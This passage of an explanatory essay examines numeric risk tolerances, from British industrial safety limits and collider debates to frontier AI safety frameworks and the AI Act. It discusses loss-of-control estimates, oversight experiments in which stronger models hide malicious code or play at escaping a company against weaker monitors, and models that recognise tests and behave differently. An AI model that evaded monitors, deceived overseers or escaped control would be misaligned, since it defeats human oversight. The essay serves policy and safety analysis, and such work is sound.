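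The line also reflects a judgement about chemical accidents in a country that carries on afterwards, and HSE doubted that it would suit even a burst dam. With a slope of −1, it treats the death of everyone as being as bad as 164 million separate accidents with 50 deaths each. *Extinction of the human species* explains that an extinction event would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people live in, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or reproduce. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of people would leave 82 million, who might rebuild. Yet the line would permit that disaster only 1 per cent more often than extinction.

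HSE's limits on individual risk are even less suitable. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the chance that it happens. The public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would therefore allow a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century. Even the "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million a year would mean 8,200 expected deaths a year worldwide.

### Limits that scientists have proposed

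Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists considered whether the explosion could set off a chain reaction that burned the atmosphere or the oceans. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. By her account, Compton had decided not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million, and calculations put it slightly lower.

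Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could not find a calculation that would produce the three-in-a-million figure Buck attributed to Compton. The wartime analysis argued from established physics that a runaway reaction was not to be expected, and it contained no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, suggested through an intermediary in 2000 that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that he did regard three in a million as roughly the highest risk he would accept. With today's population, that risk equals about 25,000 expected deaths.

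Kent was writing about a newer worry, some people's fear that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists could use the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to put an upper bound on the risk, because similar collisions happen naturally in space. One group's main bound was 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life, which the group called safe and stringent.

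That bound allows 120 expected deaths when multiplied by the six billion people then alive. Kent argues that no government would have approved a collider that was certain to kill 120 people, and that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number. The leader of a safety panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd". But HSE does the same multiplication when it values a safety valve, and it is hard to see why it should stop being valid when the number of deaths is large. The bound was also only an upper limit, so the true risk could have been lower, and according to accepted physics it was zero.

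Kent derived a limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which calls for further reductions until the yearly risk of serious harm is below 1 in a million. The events it covers would typically kill about five people. Killing six billion is roughly a billion times worse, so a consistent limit would be about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent then added the people who would never be born. If ten billion people at a time live for a century each, and the Earth lasts another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to about 1 in 10²² a year.

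The first of these limits gives every death equal weight, as a slope of −1 does, yet it is about a thousand times stricter than the extended chemical line. This is because it starts from Britain's policy for radioactive waste, which is much stricter than the country's criterion for chemical sites. Consistency with existing policy therefore cannot settle the number, because existing policies are inconsistent with one another.

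Kent concedes that these limits leave out benefits. In principle, a small chance that a collider leads to a discovery that saves many lives could outweigh a smaller chance of disaster. But that would be a reason to accept the risk, whereas physicists had told the public that there was hardly any.

People involved in collider policy also discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is lower than the risk from asteroids. Kent puts the yearly chance of a strike by an asteroid 10 kilometres across at about 1 in 100 million, and the chance of one that wipes out humanity at perhaps a tenth of that.

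For AI, the best-known number comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades AI companies on safety, Russell asked for proof that they can reduce the annual risk of losing control to 1 in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". The comparison is loose, since the American benchmark for severe core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, and HSE's 1988 estimate for an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor was about 1 in a million. Russell's figure is stricter than either, as it should be for a larger harm, but he does not derive it in the Index.

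*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-author, had also worked on collider risks. The paper treats the constant as a quantity to estimate and does not propose a maximum for it. It describes the Compton story as apocryphal and gives Compton's threshold as three in 100,000, ten times the figure that Kent took from the published interview.

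The table compares the limits, using a population of 8.2 billion throughout.

| Proposal | Limit | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| British line, slope −1 | 1.2 in a trillion a year | 0.01 a year |
| British line, slope −2 | 7 in 10²¹ a year | 6 in 100 billion a year |
| Compton, by Buck's account | 3 in a million, once | 25,000, once |
| Kent, from radiation policy | 1 in 10¹⁵ a year | 8 in a million a year |
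| Kent, counting future lives | 1 in 10²² a year | 8 in 10 trillion a year, among people now alive |
| Asteroid test | 1 in a billion a year | 8 a year |
| Russell, for loss of control to AI | 1 in 100 million a year | 82 a year, if everyone died |

The yearly limits span fourteen orders of magnitude. Russell's, at one in a hundred million, is the most lenient, and is about 8,000 times looser than the British line with a slope of −1. It is generous by the standard that HSE applies to a chemical site, though an AI company might find it absurdly demanding.

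Compton's limit covered a single decision, whereas an AI company might take a comparable risk with every new model. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated risks. If each attempt to keep control of a new system fails with probability p, and the attempts come at regular intervals, the time until there is an even chance of having lost control is

interval × ln(½) / ln(1 − p)

With one attempt a year and a 1 per cent chance of failure, that time is 69 years. With a 10 per cent chance it is less than seven. At Russell's figure it would be about 69 million years.

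### How often nature would do it

The asteroid test covers a single natural hazard. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) covers all natural hazards at once, including unknown ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of natural extinction were constant at 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so a higher risk is unlikely. The genus *Homo* has lasted about two million years, which lowers the 1 in 87,000 bound to 1 in 870,000.

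Nobody could do this calculation if humanity had died out, so treating our survival as evidence may bias the result. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested for this bias using several models of how long a species might take to develop science. In the simplest model, correcting for it raised the bounds by less than a factor of two, however slowly science developed. Survival would be useless as evidence only if science needed a nearly fixed period almost as long as human history so far, which they find implausible.

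These are upper bounds, and the asteroid figures suggest that the natural risk could be far below them. They also apply only to dangers that earlier humans faced, so humanity's survival for two hundred thousand years without AI can't be used to estimate how dangerous AI is.

Kent is not persuaded that a new risk is acceptable just because it adds little to the natural one. Nearly everyone now alive will die of natural causes within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unconsenting people a year could hardly defend itself by pointing out that far more people die naturally. A limit of 1 in 870,000 would allow about 9,400 expected deaths a year. The natural rate is useful for showing how large an artificial risk is, but it does not justify adding one.

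### What a clean record can establish

The argument from human survival is a version of a general rule about tests without failures. Suppose a system fails with the same probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open:

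p ≈ 3 / n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. To support Russell's figure at the same confidence level, the world would have to run advanced AI for 300 million years without losing control. Supporting the figure from the British line with a slope of −1 would take about 2.5 trillion years.

Aviation has had the same trouble with numbers that are much easier to check. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one such computer would wait 1.14 million years on average for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 of them at once.

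Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, also examined a shortcut in which programmers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to find. Across the six programs in that experiment, finding the last bug would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly concludes that there is scientific justification for claiming only "relatively modest" software reliability.

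An AI developer can copy a model far more easily than an aircraft maker can build another aircraft. Ten million copies could log ten billion hours of testing in six weeks. That would be more than enough to measure some things, such as how often a model tries to disable a monitor in a simulated office.

The bound from these trials would not measure the chance of a takeover. All copies of the model have the same flaws, so ten million of them could behave well in every test and then fail together in a situation the tests left out, just as a program that mishandles 29 February fails on every computer at once. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it is invalid if the model can recognise a test and behave differently. A takeover would also depend on how people, companies and other AI systems respond, which a developer can simulate only crudely.

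Heavy use of a model also makes its safety harder to show by testing. Suppose a model completes ten million test tasks without a dangerous act. The true rate could still be 3 in 10 million. If customers then give the model a billion tasks a year, the test results are consistent with up to 300 dangerous acts a year. Most might be harmless, but the developer would need some other argument to show that none could lead to a catastrophe.

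### When the argument is less reliable than the number

Since no test can confirm a tiny probability, anyone who claims one has to derive it from a theory or a model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a derivation gives the probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

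P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if it does. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the reasoning is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Adding the chance that the reasoning is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, about one in a billion, brings the total to just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

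An estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. By one estimate, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

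Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in that argument. Observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected bound was still less than one in a trillion a year. Kent, one of the critics, also made a mistake. He had doubled one of the collider bounds when copying it, and did not correct the error until 2015.

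The physicist Michelangelo Mangano has spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If there were even a one-in-a-trillion chance that the physics behind that figure was badly wrong, the overall risk would depend far less on the figure than on how dangerous the collider would be in that case, which the calculation does not estimate.

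Under the formula, an extinction limit is very hard to meet with one argument. Suppose a developer's safety case has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The risk would stay below 1.2 in a trillion a year only if the chance of extinction given a flaw were at most about one in a billion. The developer would need to show that extinction was nearly impossible even if the safety case were flawed.

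Several independent arguments can help. If four arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in a trillion. Giddings and Mangano built their case for the Large Hadron Collider's safety this way. They argued that any black holes would evaporate, that those which did not would probably carry an electric charge and so have noticeable effects in nature, and that dangerous neutral ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. But it is difficult to make arguments independent, because people who write safety cases separately may well share mistakes, as programmers who work separately do.

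Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning does not forbid every action. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but they say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that refusing to drop it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own method. If there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

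### Estimates for AI

Nobody has offered a derivation of this kind for advanced AI, and the published estimates are far above one in a billion. Russell says that chief executives of AI companies admit the risk of losing control could be one in ten, one in five or one in three, and "can neither justify nor improve those numbers". Engels and colleagues report that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the probability at 10 to 20 per cent in 2023, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers it negligible.

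Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

These figures are hard to compare because losing control of AI need not kill everyone, and most of the estimates don't specify a period. Converting those to yearly rates requires an added assumption. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 per cent a year, which is 500,000 times Russell's limit and about four billion times the British line with a slope of −1. A 5 per cent risk spread evenly over a century would still be about 50,000 times Russell's limit.

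Estimates of extinction risk are also opinions. Others can check a forecaster's record of being right about AI products or benchmark scores, but nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Some executives may exaggerate the danger because it makes their products sound powerful, and others may play it down to keep regulators away. Survey respondents read the same essays and talk to one another, so agreement among a thousand of them is much weaker evidence than a thousand separate measurements.

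### What the risk models have measured

Researchers have begun trying to replace opinion with models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes two 2025 proposals that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. One covers identifying and analysing the risks of advanced AI, and the other is a complete framework for managing them. But Ziosi and colleagues find that such methods have been used comparatively little in AI so far, and that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form.

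One project chose AI-enabled cyberattacks as its first case for a numerical method. These attacks suit modelling because they are common and their damage can be measured in money. In a hypothetical example, criminals attempt 1,000 attacks a year on a country's hospitals, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs £1 million, so the annual damage is £20 million. If an AI model raised the success rate to 3 per cent, the damage would rise to £30 million. A year of insurance claims and police reports would show whether that forecast was roughly right, and the modellers could correct it, but they can't correct a model of human extinction in that way.

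Engels and colleagues came closer to the harm in question. They had stronger language models try to outwit weaker ones in four games, and used the results to predict how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grew. In one game the stronger model hid malicious behaviour in a computer program and the weaker one had to spot it, and in another the stronger model played an AI trying to escape from a company. They report results for a gap of 400 points on the chess rating scale, which means the stronger of two chess players would be expected to score about 91 per cent. They assumed that developers would bridge the gap in the best number of steps, using each newly trusted model to oversee the next.

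| Game | Predicted chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. These are also chances of winning a game in which the models were instructed to deceive, and Engels and colleagues warn that playing at escape is very different from escaping. They hope that more realistic versions will one day yield a real estimate of the Compton constant. For now the work shows how to calculate the chance that a chain of overseers fails, and which features of a game favour the overseer. The predicted failure rates (48 to 91 per cent) are too far above one in a hundred million to show whether a developer could reach that level.

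### Using a bad estimate against a very small limit

Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" and recommend that numerical limits inform companies' decisions without determining them. This is good advice if the estimate and the limit are close together. When the limit is 1 per cent and honest analysts produce estimates from 0.1 to 5 per cent, a strict rule would mostly reward whoever produced the lowest number.

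An extinction limit is different because the gap between the limit and the estimated risk is so wide that even an imprecise estimate can show the limit is exceeded. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) says that risk managers commonly have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. It adds that the worry about tiny probabilities taking over every decision doesn't apply here, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

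The flawed-argument formula supports this. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the pessimists' reasoning is sound, and that the risk over the next 20 years is 10 per cent if it is and zero if it is not. The combined risk is then 0.1 per cent over 20 years, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 5,000 times Russell's limit. To get below the limit, the regulator would have to be about 99.9998 per cent sure that the reasoning is unsound, rather than 99 per cent. Doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate a great deal but lowers a high one only in proportion to the doubt.

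LeCun could answer that the regulator has no grounds for giving the pessimists even a 1 per cent chance of being right, and that anyone could halt any technology by inventing a frightening story about it. This answer has some force against a story with no mechanism and no informed supporters, such as the one about the pencil. It is harder to defend when the people building the technology, and a large share of researchers in the field, give the story a probability of 5 per cent or more. They could all be wrong, but a critic would need extraordinary confidence to put the chance that they are right below 2 in a million.

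With a limit this low, a regulator can therefore have grounds to refuse permission long before anyone could show that the risk is small enough to approve. Approval would require something like the physicists' case that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, which Bethe considered definitive because the conditions for a runaway reaction could not plausibly arise. That case drew on well-tested laws about how nuclei react and lose energy. There is no comparable theory of what a highly capable AI system will do, so for now a developer who accepted Russell's number would be accepting something close to a ban.

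## What frontier AI developers write in place of either form

Most AI developers limit catastrophic risk with capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger required safeguards. A company sets out its thresholds in a frontier safety framework, its published policy on catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Under a hypothetical threshold, once a model could help a chemistry student make a nerve agent, the company would have to filter requests about poisons and protect the model from theft.

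The assurance levels for aircraft software also specify the work developers must do instead of a failure rate. An auditor can check that work against a list of objectives, but AI companies often describe safeguards only by the result they should achieve.

### How the frameworks define enough safety

The table compares the 2025 frameworks of five developers, drawing mainly on Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

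| Developer | What triggers stronger safeguards | How much risk may remain | If safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A capability threshold | "Acceptable levels" | Pause training of more capable models |
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Halt development at "Critical" |
| Google DeepMind | A "Critical Capability Level" | An internal review must find the safeguards adequate | No firm commitment to halt |
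| Meta | A model would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | "Moderate levels" | Stop development |
| xAI | Scores on tests of behaviour | Scores within set limits | "May" temporarily shut the system down |

Two of the companies put numbers on the harm. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For misuse, xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A numeric tolerance also needs a frequency, which both thresholds lack. HSE's criterion for chemical sites, for example, pairs a number of deaths with a frequency, and an inspector could not use it to judge a plant without both.

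OpenAI also has an unusually precise threshold for AI that improves itself. A model would reach it by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The threshold measures how fast AI is improving, so it could serve as a key risk indicator, but it does not measure how much danger the company accepts at that speed.

Thresholds can affect decisions even when nobody is sure a model has crossed one. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

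Some frameworks measure risk against a baseline. Meta's "uniquely enable" criterion excludes a model that adds nothing to what criminals can already do with other tools. OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let them consider competitors' safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk if a rival had already released a dangerous model without equivalent protection.

A limit set relative to existing models can let risk accumulate, because each release can raise the baseline. If each new model may make a successful attack at most 10 per cent more likely than the models already on sale do, the chance could be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even if every company complied.

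### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

Stelling and her co-authors at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

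The companies did especially badly on risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. No company stated a tolerance that combined the severity of a harm with its probability, and the best score on that criterion was 10 per cent. Meta received that score for hoping its framework would encourage research on quantifying risks, and OpenAI and the start-up Magic received the same score for defining severe harm partly in numbers. None of the twelve companies described a process for choosing a tolerance.

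Google DeepMind went furthest in declining to adopt either form. It called its capability levels for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, "exploratory and intended for illustration only", and therefore attached no acceptance criteria to them.

The overall scores depend on judgement and measure what a company has written, which may be better or worse than what it does. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. But Stelling and colleagues needed little judgement to find that no framework stated an acceptable probability of a catastrophe.

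### Anthropic's policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels", which implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic never put a figure on "acceptable", but the policy contained a stop rule, which none of the banks described earlier had for financial crime.

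The first version also set a numerical safety margin, under which Anthropic was supposed to test models early enough to leave a sixfold buffer of computing power before they reached a dangerous level. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its policy history that after a year it found that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it could not confidently predict one with its methods. Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much further models might improve. It also replaced tests specified in advance with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold.

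The same version made the pause easier to avoid. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third safety level, ASL-3, which includes filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. This was a success for the threshold method, because the company built better filters to meet its own standard. But Anthropic (2026) found later thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Those tests could not show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial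 did not settle the matter.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, dropped the language that implied a pause, the higher safety levels planned for future models, and the duty to make an affirmative case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It also turned protection against theft by hostile states into a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. The company gave competition as its main reason. It remains committed to its existing ASL-3 protections regardless of what rivals do.

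For the most dangerous models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety, for instance that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is again a comparison with a baseline, and the policy does not say how large an increase would be significant.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make the strong argument before continuing development. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument. It must then match their level of protection. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and careless.

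### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Under the policy, a highly capable model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic has revised that threshold repeatedly. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and another for a dramatic acceleration of progress. Version 3.0 merged the two into a single test of whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. In April 2026 the company explained that "progress" meant progress in AI's overall capabilities, since doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

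In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power normally have the combined effect of a ninefold increase in computing power each year, so doubling the rate means an increase of about 81 times (9²) in one year. The threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for much of the acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI research tools offset a slowdown from other causes and the overall rate of progress stays constant.

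*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects.

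Acting on a forecast is sensible when the danger may arrive quickly. It also makes the limit hard for an outsider to check, because the evidence includes predictions about models that do not exist yet.

Crossing the threshold does not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The planned measures include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, and better tests of Claude's behaviour and of the filters. Anthropic must delay only in the two competitive situations, but it may choose to pause at other times. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was a substantial restraint, but the company can choose when to end it.

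### Risk Reports and their verbal grades

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Each report must describe how a catastrophe could happen, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain why the benefits justify that risk. The first report, published in February 2026, includes a section on the benefits of Anthropic operating as a frontier AI company.

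The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether development goes ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve it too. The policy sets no level of risk at which they must refuse.

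Anthropic said that these reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. Its overall ratings, however, are in words:

- In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible".
- In April, Anthropic called the overall risk from a newer model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models".
- In August, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

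These grades are useful because they show that Anthropic thinks the risk is rising, but they do not show by how much or which grade would be too high.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a numerical method. For misalignment, it breaks the expected harm into factors, such as the chance that a model has a hidden fault and the chance that safeguards fail to contain it, but it grades these factors in words. It rates a severe, unnoticed fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere as "very unlikely", and the company as "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such a fault exists.

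Readers who multiply these grades can get very different probabilities. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 100 and assume that safeguards fail 40 per cent of the time, which gives 1 in 250. Another might assume 1 in 10,000 and 20 per cent, which gives 1 in 50,000. Both readings are hypothetical, and readers can't tell from the wording which is closer to what Anthropic believes.

METR (2026), an outside research group that evaluates AI models, examined the February report's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. After seeing some non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. It could reach that conclusion without showing that the risk was higher. But without a stated maximum, neither METR nor Anthropic could say whether a higher risk rating would have exceeded a limit.

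Anthropic's measurements are also becoming less informative. Axios reported that in August the company was less confident than before in its assessment of an unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in what models could do.

The August report was much more useful about a safeguard. Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological-weapons requests had not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap covered 133 million chats, according to The Next Web. An auditor with access to the company's systems could have found this in a day. A rule that the filter must run on every conversation is an operational limit, and a breach is visible even if no one can estimate the chance of an attack. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of the reports, welcomed the company's willingness to reveal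 mistakes that it did not have to disclose.

### xAI's two numbers

In its 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

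The company can measure both limits before release, and an outsider with the same questions could repeat the tests. Stelling and colleagues wrote that no company specified a measurable threshold for its safeguards against misuse, but the limit on restricted queries seems to be one.

Neither figure is a tolerance for harm. If users sent a million restricted queries to a model just inside the first limit, it would answer nearly 50,000 of them. The model would meet the limit whether most of those answers were useless to an attacker or one supplied the missing step in making a weapon. A refused user can also rephrase the question. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of an answer.

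The limit on dishonesty is less directly related to any catastrophe. A model that lied in 49 per cent of the test cases would pass. Its score would be a poor predictor of whether it would deceive its developers about something important, because the test cases may look nothing like that situation.

A draft of xAI's framework also contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded those thresholds. xAI left them out of the final framework, published in August. The draft was not binding, but the thresholds would have started to matter once Grok 4 exceeded them.

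### Acceptance criteria in law

A company that breaks a voluntary framework may suffer only damage to its reputation. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A court could much more easily decide whether a filter was running than whether a risk was "moderate".

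The European Union asks for more explicit criteria. Developers can sign the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Commitment 4 of the code's safety and security chapter requires signatories to explain how they decide whether each systemic risk (a large-scale risk from the most capable models) is acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

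The usual method is to define measurable tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The tiers may also use risk estimates, and a company may choose other criteria if tiers do not suit the danger. The Code therefore permits a maximum probability but does not require one. For example, a company could define a tier as the ability to guide a chemistry student through making a nerve agent, test whether its model has that ability, and justify its safeguards without estimating how many people might die.

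Loss of control is one of the risks every signatory has to assess. A framework with no acceptance criteria for misalignment, like Google DeepMind's in 2025, would not be enough by itself, though a signatory can put the criteria in another document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, so European officials would examine more than its voluntary policy.

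Since August 2026 the European Commission, whose AI Office supervises these models, has been able to fine developers who break the Act up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is a far heavier penalty than California's. But developers still propose and justify the tiers themselves, and the AI Office has to judge their reasons without a common maximum risk to compare them with.

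## Why developers avoid both zero and a number

AI developers have publicly explained why they do not use a numeric tolerance, mostly by saying that risk is hard to measure. Other possible motives, such as fear of lawsuits, have to be inferred from how companies behave and what has happened in other industries.

### What developers have said

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the clearest explanation. The Forum is an industry body whose members that year were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepts that numeric limits have the most direct link to harm and have worked in aviation. But aviation regulators had records of past failures and knew how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such history, their systems may fail in new ways, and the harm depends on how people and institutions respond. The Forum calls capability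 thresholds an "effective compromise".

Later in 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* added that AI companies have to worry more about deliberate misuse than aircraft makers do, and that the same biological skill can help discover a drug or build a weapon.

Researchers outside the companies agree that the estimates are poor. This is a better reason to avoid relying on a number than to avoid stating one. HSE set its limit for workers without needing an estimate for any particular chemical plant. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies choose a maximum risk now and use it to help set their capability thresholds.

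For example, a company might accept at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance that its model enables a biological attack. If its analysts think a model able to guide a novice would create a 1 in 1,000 chance without safeguards, the safeguards have to prevent at least nine attacks in ten. The analysts could be badly wrong, but outsiders would know what the safeguards were meant to achieve.

Anthropic says it dropped the language that implied a pause because the thresholds were ambiguous, the political climate favours competitiveness over safety, and some safeguards are beyond what any company can provide alone. It quotes RAND, a research organisation, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. RAND's finding is good evidence because it comes from outside the AI industry and concerns a specific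 protection. Anthropic adds that it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

These reasons explain why Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but not why it put no figure on "acceptable" risk in 2023, when its policy still implied that it would pause.

Google came closer to describing an acceptable risk in 2018, when it said it would proceed with potentially harmful AI only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold, since what it permits depends entirely on how Google applies it.

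### Zero, and a number that a developer could meet

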